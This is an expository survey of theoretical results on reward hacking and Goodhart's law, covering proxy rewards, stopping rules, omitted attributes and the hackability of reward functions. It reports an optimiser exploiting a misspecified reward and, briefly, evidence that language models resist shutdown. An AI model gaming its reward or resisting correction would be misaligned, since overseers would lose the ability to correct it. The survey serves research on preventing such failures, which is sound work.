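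Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop, counting any drop above zero. This supports the researchers' description of the effect as common but not universal, though the share could change if the rewards were drawn differently. On a scale where the worst policy has a true reward of 0 and the best has 1, drop sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution, with many small drops and few large ones. In follow-up runs on randomly generated environments, the average drop, including runs without one, was about 1 to 3% of the scale, according to the researchers' fitted lines. The triangle's drop of 0.19 on the same scale is therefore severe.

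Drops were larger for proxies further from the true reward, as the geometry suggests, though distance explained only 8% of the variation in drop size. Closer proxies tended to reach their peak later. The number of states made no significant difference. Agents with a smaller discount factor, which are more short-sighted, had slightly smaller drops.

With the stopping rule there were no drops at all, but stopping was expensive. The losses of true reward under the exp(Q/α) version were as follows, and those of the other version were similar:

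| Environment | Mean loss from stopping | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with a cost-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Plain grid | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

In some runs the loss was negative, so stopping left the policy with more true reward. Karwowski and colleagues plotted the loss against the size of the drop for the runs that had one, and their fitted line crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21. Below that size, stopping gave up more true reward on average than it saved, although individual runs varied widely around the line. The rule therefore protects against a drop, but it usually gave up more reward than the drop would have removed. The researchers recommend it when avoiding a drop is essential.

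Optimising a proxy can also fail to raise the true reward at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a language model for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the polytope picture, this resembles a proxy at about 90° from the true reward. Stopping training early would not have helped, because there was no early improvement in the true reward to preserve.

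### What the designer has to know

The stopping rule needs a bound on the angle between the reward being optimised and the true reward, which the designer can't observe directly. A bound that is too large stops the process sooner than necessary, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that one that is too small may give a result as bad as having no rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward in a sample of cases. An optimiser could also pause whenever the current bound no longer guarantees progress, get better information about the true reward, and then continue. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the information eventually becomes exact.

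The exact algorithm is also hard to compute, because it requires projecting onto the polytope and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 512 states and 4 actions, there are about 10³⁰⁸. The researchers therefore used their two training methods as approximations to steepest ascent. Occupancy measures are hard to obtain as well, because in large environments one has to estimate them by running the policy many times.

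A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' forum summary of the paper suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy gives points for moving right, early training will also make the character more likely to fall into a pit. If the candidate rewards included one for falling into pits, the rule would have to stop training before the character learned to pass the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle excludes such opposed rewards. That is a good answer if the bound is small, but the worry largely remains if the bound is close to 90°.

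John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation and has little to do with approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward for every option, then the option that maximises the proxy has a true reward within 2ε of the best, because the proxy overrates the chosen option by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε. In the famous failures, the proxy stops being even approximately right. When the British in India paid for dead snakes, people began to farm them, so the number of dead snakes no longer reflected what the British wanted.

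One of the paper's authors accepted much of this. The projected angle depends on all states and actions, including those nobody has seen yet. Before anyone farmed snakes, the bounty may have looked almost perfect, but the angle between it and the true reward was already large. So the theorem covers the case, but a designer who estimated the angle from familiar behaviour would have set a bound far below the true angle, which would have voided the guarantee.

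### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Later work tries to start from what a designer can know about familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In one of its tests, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally, but it may be arbitrarily wrong when they don't.

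A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, so the triangle's 36.9° would correspond to a correlation of 0.8. Unlike the triangle's angle, though, this correlation weights each state and action by how often the base policy visits it. Laidlaw and colleagues also define failure differently: an optimised policy has hacked its reward if it earns less true reward than the base policy. With the starting load as the base, the robots' final load would not count as reward hacking despite the Goodhart drop, because its true reward is 1.5, compared with 0.75 at the start.

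An alternative to stopping early is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's. The distance is the square root of the χ² divergence. With each measure scaled to sum to 1, the divergence is the sum of the squared difference in each entry divided by the base policy's entry. If the base policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 10% of the time, that action adds 0.81 to the divergence. If the base policy had taken it only 0.01% of the time, it would add about 100, and if the base policy never took it, the divergence would be infinite.

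The penalty is therefore steepest where the proxy has been tested least. With the right weight, which depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, it guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In all of Laidlaw and colleagues' test environments, penalising changes in occupancy measures led to better true reward than the usual practice of penalising changes in action probabilities. They are sceptical of hard constraints as an alternative because someone still has to specify the constraints correctly.

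Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, search for the policy that does best under the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. With suitable scaling, they maximise r times the policy's expected proxy reward minus √(1 − r²) times the size of the part of its change in occupancy that is unrelated to the proxy. This is the same calculation as Karwowski and colleagues' worst-case method, with r as the cosine of θ, but in a space weighted by the base policy's visits.

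They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and a language model. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case improvement is the less surprising result, since the method maximises the worst case. They also found that the earlier method's policies still visited some states that the base policy never did. The network that estimated the differences in occupancy had too little training, so a penalty that should have been prohibitive was too small.

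Liu and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.9 for insulin dosing and 0.3 for traffic. These correspond to angles of about 26° and 73°.

Limiting an agent's capabilities may have a similar effect to limiting how far it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a proxy with even a modest amount of information can be useful. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

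For language models, researchers usually limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large this limit should be when the proxy is a reward model learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL limit K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The limit should therefore grow with log M. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a higher one risks optimising errors in the proxy.

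More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

Their theory assumes that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a result for heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme values are much more common. For such rewards, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. A model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour, as measured by the KL penalty, and still fail to do what the designer wanted.

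## What happens to the things the reward leaves out?

The reward function at the hospital warehouse gave medicine some weight, but too little. Many reward functions give no weight to something the designer wants, as the parcel count does with breakages. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a model to find out when leaving variables out of the objective does harm, as Russell worried it could.

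In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. True utility, U, rises with every attribute and depends only on the state, not on the actions that led to it. The machine maximises a proxy that rises with each of J of these attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy ignores the other attributes, which are called *unmentioned*.

The world limits the attributes in two ways. A cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero, and each attribute has a lower bound. In the parcel warehouse, the attributes might be deliveries, unbroken parcels and room for people to walk. Each takes up time or floor space, and none can be less than zero.

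In the model, the machine starts in some state and moves through feasible states without jumps. It can take any route, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

### Down to the lower bound

Theorem 1 states that if the machine settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is a swap:

1. Suppose the machine settles at a state where an unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound.
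2. Lower k slightly. The proxy stays the same because it doesn't depend on k, but the cost falls because it depends on every attribute.
3. Spend the saving on a mentioned attribute. Since the cost varies without jumps, the saving covers at least a small increase.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy. The old state was therefore not the proxy's best, so the machine would not have settled there.

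The argument holds for any optimiser that finishes optimising the proxy, whatever its method. But it assumes that lowering any attribute always frees something that can be used to raise the proxy. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that a casual reader could miss how heavily the argument depends on its "strictly increasing" assumptions.

Suppose the warehouse's owner likes tidy aisles for their own sake, and clutter also slows the robots down. A robot that maximises deliveries will keep the aisles fairly tidy even though its reward function doesn't mention tidiness. The model excludes this case because it assumes that a less tidy warehouse could always deliver slightly more. Before applying the theorem to a real omission, one has to check whether neglecting that attribute further would always improve the proxy, however neglected it already is.

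Neth points out that the theorem's proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but does not use the assumption that true utility also rises with them. The theorem therefore also covers a proxy that measures something worthless in itself. Suppose the owner cares only about deliveries but rewards distance driven. If driving and delivering compete for the same hours, a strong enough optimiser will drive all day and deliver nothing. Neth takes this to explain why correlations between a proxy and a goal tend to disappear under optimisation pressure.

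### Two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

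The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high at first. As it optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried all six pairs of attributes as the proxy, and true utility ended below its starting level every time.

To see why, suppose revenue and quality each start at 2, while diversity and well-being each start at 6. Suppose also that no attribute can be negative, and that the system treats the two attributes in each pair alike.

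| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system passes through the best possible state but doesn't stop there, because the proxy can still rise. After that, each gain in revenue and quality is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it.

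### How low utility can go

Theorem 1 doesn't establish that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a case where it is optimal. Two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither attribute can be negative, the proxy's best state is y = 5 with x at its lower bound of 0. This is also the best state for true utility, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the total.

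Theorem 2 gives a condition under which harm is certain. For every utility level u, the set of states that the cost function permits and that have utility of at least u must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its boundary and has a finite extent. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function forbids or that has utility below u. The condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds.

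If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits something, any unmentioned attribute k and any utility level u, however low, there is a threshold for k's lower bound. If the bound is below that threshold, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or less. The proof uses the swap again. Because the set of permitted states with true utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the machine can lower k and raise a mentioned attribute, provided that k's lower bound is low enough to allow it. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any permitted state with true utility of u or more, so a machine that fully maximises the proxy must end up below u.

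The theorem's converse also holds. If the condition fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are one reason the condition can hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if three things are true: utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; the utility added by further units of an attribute, relative to their cost, falls towards zero; and the cost of a further unit always stays above some positive minimum.

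They also cite Theorem 2 to explain the losses in the ranking example, but the example fits the theorem only loosely. The model requires that cutting an attribute further frees capacity. In the example, a cut below zero uses up capacity instead, because the attribute's square starts to grow again. With lower bounds of zero, the example does fit the model, but then true utility can't fall arbitrarily low. It ends at 14.14, which is a loss from a start of 16 but would be a small gain from a start of 14.

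### Too weak and too strong

Neth's main objection to the compactness condition is that it can hold when maximising the proxy leaves the world better than it was. His example has two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty, with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

True utility is x + y, which reaches its maximum of about 6.64 when both attributes are about 3.32. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. By Theorem 1, the machine ends with y = 0, which leaves 2ˣ ≤ 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

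Whether this is harmful depends on where the machine started. The table is based on the assumption that the machine raises x as far as it can before it lowers y.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| When x can rise no further without lowering y | 6.58 | 6 |
| At the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Change from start to end | −1.75 | +0.25 |

The compactness condition holds in both columns because it doesn't depend on the starting point. From (2, 2), the machine does more good than harm, despite a Goodhart drop from 6 to 4.25. During that drop, it gives up two units of y to gain a quarter of a unit of x, and the loss stops only because y can't go below zero.

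Theorem 2 is consistent with this, because it promises harm only if the lower bound is low enough. Suppose beauty could be negative, so that the world could contain positive ugliness:

| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

If the lower bound were anything below about −0.26, the start at (2, 2) would lose as well. The theorem therefore shows what would happen if unmentioned attributes could get very bad, but not that they can in our world. Many attributes have an obvious floor. For example, a warehouse can't break more parcels than it has.

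Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it fails for every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some level m, then every state has utility of at least m, so the condition requires the whole set of states that the cost function permits to be compact. That set is never compact, because attributes can be lowered for ever without exceeding the cost limit.

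This excludes cases that look just like the harmful ones. Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). Every pair of states keeps its order, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), the machine still ends with no beauty, and (3, 3) is still better than the state it ends in. But utility now has a floor, so the compactness condition fails. Theorem 2 is still correct, because utility with a floor can't become arbitrarily low, but the harm people worry about doesn't have to be unlimited. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is a reason not to require them.

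### Two kinds of balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions on what the unmentioned attributes are worth. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, all the unmentioned attributes end up at their lower bounds, so the machine can't end in one of those states.

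This modest conclusion holds for both starting points in the example, including the one from which the machine improves things. Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were parties dividing a fixed budget, a good settlement would give something to at least one of the parties with no representative at the table.

*Actual Balance* holds when some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it began. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

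Neth illustrates the condition with a university department that measures research by counting papers. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But no number of papers of the least possible significance will match the research it does now.

| Condition | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) | Survives squeezing utility into 0 to 1 | What follows if it holds |
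|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds | No | Utility falls as low as you like if a lower bound is low enough |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds | Yes | The machine doesn't end in a best state |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails | Yes | The machine ends in a worse state than it started from |

The two balance conditions also assume less about utility. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that mapping a fixed list of numbers to a single value could capture human preferences. Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked. This answers part of the reviewer's doubt, though the attributes are still numbers.

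Given Theorem 1, however, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem puts the attribute at its lower bound, and the condition is that all feasible states with the attribute at that bound are worse than the present. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition is true in a given case. This is hard to check, because the condition covers every such state, including those with far more of the mentioned attributes than anyone has seen.

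It can also change as the machine's resources grow. Suppose better technology raises the limit in the example from 20 to 100. The machine would still end with no beauty, but x would reach 6.63, which is more than the 6 that the present state, (3, 3), is worth. Actual Balance would fail there too. Yet the best attainable utility would now be 11.29, so the machine would fall short by 4.66 instead of 2.40.

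Neth names these two comparisons. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable utility minus the utility the proxy delivers, and *actual proxy loss* is the present utility minus the utility the proxy delivers. With the limit at 20, the ideal loss is 2.40, while the actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2). Ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up to avoid the proxy. Finding out the true utility function and maximising it would be better than using the proxy if doing so used up 2 units of utility, but worse if it used up 3.

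None of this covers a proxy that includes everything but gives it the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case.

### Only in the long run

These theorems all describe where the machine ends up, but none gives a rate. From (3, 3), where true utility is 6, the model allows the machine to raise x first, so that utility climbs to 6.58 before it falls. It could also cut y to zero first, which drops utility to 3 at once, and then raise x, which brings utility back up to 4.25. True utility can therefore improve early even when the proxy is unsound, and an early decline doesn't show how much worse things will get.

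A machine that stops early, or that has little power to change the world, may never get close to the final state. Neth accepts that any result about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the machine moves, but he thinks it would be foolish to count on the proxy failing only after we are dead.

The basic model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic contests between agents. Neth suggests that the model could include uncertainty by letting each attribute stand for its expected value. The theorems then hold unchanged, but true utility can't depend on how attributes vary together. An owner who minds losing deliveries and safety on the same day more than losing them on different days could not express that preference.

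### Keeping the rest of the world still

If the damage comes from unmentioned attributes falling, the obvious remedy is to forbid the machine to change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model. If the proxy is true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their present values, it equals true utility as long as the machine doesn't change those attributes, so raising the proxy also raises true utility.

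In the ranking example, the system would stop with revenue and quality at 3.74 and diversity and well-being still at 6. True utility would be 19.48, well above the 14.14 from unrestricted optimisation. It wouldn't reach 20, because that requires slightly lowering diversity and well-being.

It is hard to keep something constant when nobody has listed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that research on limiting a machine's impact tries to restrict how much the machine changes the world in general, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that it may be undesirable even if it is possible, because some things change without the machine. If a tree is growing in the environment and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the machine will have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

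### Updating the proxy

People can revise the objectives they set for machines. In a second version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off.

By itself this guarantees nothing, because between two reviews the machine might give up a vast amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. The only sure protection is to switch it off immediately, but that gains nothing either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes attributes more than its gain in the proxy requires. It may still sacrifice diversity for revenue, but no more than the added revenue requires.

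The person then has to choose which attributes the proxy should include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. In the ranking example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and quality are at level 2, so their sensitivity is 0.25, while diversity and well-being are at level 6, so theirs is 0.083.

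Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, then within some region around the present state, an efficient machine that raises the proxy also raises true utility. So the designers were right to start with revenue and quality, but they should not have kept that proxy after all four attributes had reached 5. When revenue and quality reach 6, their sensitivity is 0.083, while diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.74 and have a sensitivity of 0.134. The proxy should then include diversity and well-being instead.

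The guarantee lasts only if the machine stays in the safe region from one review to the next. It must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to respond. It must also not interfere with their ability to change the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining the remedies. At each review, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others constant. If utility is concave and the set of feasible states is convex, the process converges to the best state. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), sets out the proof. Utility never falls and can't rise above its maximum, so it must level off. It levels off only where the resource limit is reached and all the sensitivities are equal, since otherwise some change would still raise utility. A state at the limit with equal sensitivities is a best state.

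The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker rule applies here again, and the common sensitivity is the shadow price of the cost limit. In the ranking example, the shadow price is 0.1, the value for four attributes at 5.

The obvious objection is that designers use a proxy because they lack the knowledge all this requires. Computing sensitivities requires knowing how true utility and cost respond to each attribute. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that anyone who had the true utility function could give it to the machine. Neth makes the same point and adds that the combined method requires every attribute to be measurable in principle, the rest of the world to stay the same, and the compactness condition to hold.

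The objection defeats the guarantee of reaching the best state, but it is weaker against the practice of revising proxies. A designer may be able to say that a feed now has plenty of revenue and too little diversity without being able to write a formula for the value of either. Neth also accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. He is more cautious about requiring good results on several proxies at once, because they may all omit the same thing.

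### Doing without a proxy, or stopping in time

In decision theory, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c whenever it prefers a to b and b to c, acts as if it maximised some utility function. This might mean that nobody has to write one down, but Neth thinks it gives almost no guidance. The axioms require coherence, and a coherent AI system could still kill everyone. One could also ask the system to learn people's preferences, but under suitable assumptions that is equivalent to learning their utility function, so the original difficulty returns.

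He is more sympathetic to what he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the machine maximise it, and stop it as soon as true utility begins to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat the process. They only need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. Unlike Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, this method needs no bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, but it acts only once the loss has begun, while their rule acts before any loss occurs.

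From (2, 2) in Neth's example, a machine that raises x first would stop soon after true utility reached 6, instead of continuing until utility fell to 4.25. But if it lowered y first, utility would fall immediately, and people would have to stop it before it had gained anything. The method doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement.

Neth finds it plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may keep a failing target in force. For AI systems, it also requires that the machine can be switched off. He mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Even so, he thinks shutdown is a more tractable problem than constructing an ideal proxy for every state.

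Noticing the fall may be the harder part. If people left an attribute out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it, they may not see it decline, and the effects may appear long after the optimisation that caused them. They would also have to identify the cause. Suppose well-being on the platform drops in a month when the ranking system's proxy rose. The ranking may have caused the drop, or it may have helped while hostile accounts did more harm, in which case switching off the ranking would make things worse.

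## How much depends on which reward functions are assumed possible?

The hospital warehouse's robots ended up carrying no medicine because their reward function gave stationery the larger weight. Whether that was bad luck depends on which weights are assumed possible. Suppose every direction of reward is equally likely, including those that punish deliveries. The triangle's normal cones then cover 135° of the 360° for all stationery, 135° for all medicine and 90° for empty robots, so 62.5% of reward functions leave the hospital without medicine. If both weights must be positive, and all such directions are equally likely, the share is 50%. If the designers also always give medicine the larger weight, the share is zero.

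The robots and their limits are the same in all three cases, so a claim that "most" reward functions do harm means little unless it specifies which reward functions are in the class and how probable each one is. A claim that "some" reward function does harm requires specifying only the class. Several of the best-known theorems prove only this second kind of claim, which is much easier to prove.

### Many dimensions

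Claims about "most" options or rewards can also be counterintuitive when there are many quantities to choose. In a square with sides of length 1, the points more than 0.05 from every side form a smaller square with sides of 0.9. Its area is 0.81, so 19% of the original area lies within 0.05 of a side. In a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the corresponding inner cube has a volume of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so about 99.5% of the volume lies within 0.05 of a face. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that most of a high-dimensional ball also lies near its boundary.

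A machine that picked options at random from the 50-dimensional cube would thus almost always end up near a limit, with no optimisation at all. A random point is close to about five of the cube's hundred faces and touches none of them, whereas an optimiser given a linear reward with no zero weights pushes all fifty quantities to their limits. An inspector who finds a complicated system near one of its limits has learned very little about whether anything pushed it there.

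According to *Mathematics of Data Science*, two random directions in d dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√d. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, or about 6° from a right angle, and in 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the chance of the angle differing from 90° by ε or more is at most K√d (cos ε)^(d−2), where K is a constant. For a difference of 30°, the last factor is 0.32 in 10 dimensions and less than a millionth in 100.

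A reward function for ten states with ten actions each has 100 numbers. If the true reward and the proxy were independent random directions, moving along the proxy would change the true reward at about a tenth of the best possible rate, and would lower it as often as it raised it. Large angles between proxies and true rewards, and the problems they cause, would then be normal.

### The rewards people write

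Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when it is optimal for an agent to gain power, called the assumption behind this picture extremely dubious. Designers write the proxy with the goal in mind rather than picking reward functions uniformly at random, so the proxy and the goal are not independent. If the proxy is the true reward plus a random error vector half as long, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 27°, however many dimensions there are.

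*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states that two lists of numbers are nearly perpendicular when their entries are independent and average zero. Two lists of independent numbers between 0 and 1 don't average zero, and their cosine is about 0.75. But this agreement doesn't help a designer, because Karwowski and colleagues' projection removes the shared average as irrelevant to the ranking and leaves the two rewards nearly perpendicular again.

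Agreement about particular outcomes matters more. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are both lists of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, except that both give −20 for running someone over. That shared entry raises the cosine between them to about 0.8, an angle of 37°.

The example also shows that, despite Turner's objection, a proxy can be at a moderate angle to the true reward overall and still be a poor guide to everything left to optimise. Once the optimiser has stopped running people over, it can gain nothing more from the shared entry, and the other 99 are as unrelated as before. How often real proxies are like this is an empirical question. Neither the geometry nor the 19.3% of data points with a Goodhart drop can answer it, since those data points also came from randomly drawn rewards. The objection doesn't affect the vertex theorem, which holds for each linear reward separately,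 however likely that reward is.

Turner's own theorems avoid the uniform assumption by shuffling a reward function's values among the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug, and doesn't mind the delay. Any three different values can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Candy is best in two of them, so waiting is optimal in the other four. More generally, if the environment has the right symmetries, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour the action that keeps more options open.

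This is a count of reward functions, and it gives a probability only if people are equally likely to write each version. Turner conceded that they are far more likely to write some than others. In 2024 he added that the technical explanations were correct but that the speculation he had built on them seemed wrong.

### Proxies that can never do harm

One way to avoid guessing at probabilities is to look for proxies that are safe in every case. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, even if one function ranks two policies equally and the other does not. With an unhackable pair, raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

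Their example is a robot that decides which rooms of a house to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No pair of room choices is ranked in opposite orders |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy is higher for the attic alone than for the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
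| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms |

An unhackable proxy may still lead to a poor result. With the proxy in the first row, a robot that never cleans the kitchen can get the highest possible score. A reward function that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other reward function, because it never ranks one policy above another.

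If the robot can vary how often it cleans each room, the pair of rewards in the first row becomes hackable, although neither reward has changed. Suppose the robot cleans only the attic, every day. It then averages 1 point a day under both rewards. If it instead cleans the attic nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day, it averages 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, while the second scores higher under the true reward.

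Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. The proof is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start of a run and stick to the result:

1. Suppose the rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
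2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and otherwise the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily, so λ can serve as a measuring scale for each reward.
3. Suppose some other policy is level with λ = 0.4 under the true reward and with λ = 0.6 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 beats it under the true reward and loses to it under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable after all.
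4. Every policy must therefore have the same position on both scales, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike.

This proof doesn't cover an agent with no memory, because such an agent can't stick to the result of a coin toss. In a corridor, it would have to choose between left and right afresh at every step. Skalse and colleagues handle such agents using the fact that both returns are linear in the occupancy measure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, based on gradients. Unless the gradients of the two returns point the same way, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way everywhere, the two returns rank policies identically.

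The gradient proof requires only that the policy can change slightly in any direction. The sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies both allow such changes, so the theorem still applies if a designer considers only those policies on the grounds that training should end with one of them.

The definition counts two rewards as hackable whenever the projected angle between them is above zero, even if they rarely conflict. At 1°, only one in 180 of the directions in which an occupancy measure could move would raise one reward and lower the other. The proportion is about one in five for the hospital warehouse's two rewards, which are 36.9° apart, and half for perpendicular rewards.

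Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that hackable rewards don't guarantee hacking. One reason is that the definition also counts cases where the proxy reward falls while the true reward rises. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. This possibility is enough to make the two reward functions hackable, but there is no need to worry that the robot will happen to do this while learning to wash dishes.

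"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" extends its argument to narrow tasks, though it warns against strong conclusions. A reward for washing dishes is hackable as a proxy for everything people care about, even though people might hope it would be harmless because it covers so little. The paper therefore suggests limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or not optimising a reward function at all.

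### When the policies can be counted

The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as with the set of all deterministic policies in a small enough world. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

We can find a proxy that ties some policies but reverses none by gradually rotating the true reward until it points the opposite way. At some stage two policies must swap places in the ranking, and they tie at the moment they swap. Stopping at the first tie gives the proxy. If all random policies are included, there is no first tie, because even the smallest rotation that affects the ranking has already reversed some pair.

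*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this theorem by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. For example, suppose the parcel robot has a single state and can deliver with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 each minute. Every reward function ranks these three policies by how often they deliver, ranks them in reverse, or gives them all the same return. Rotating the reward leads straight from the first ranking to equal returns, so there is no useful proxy in between.

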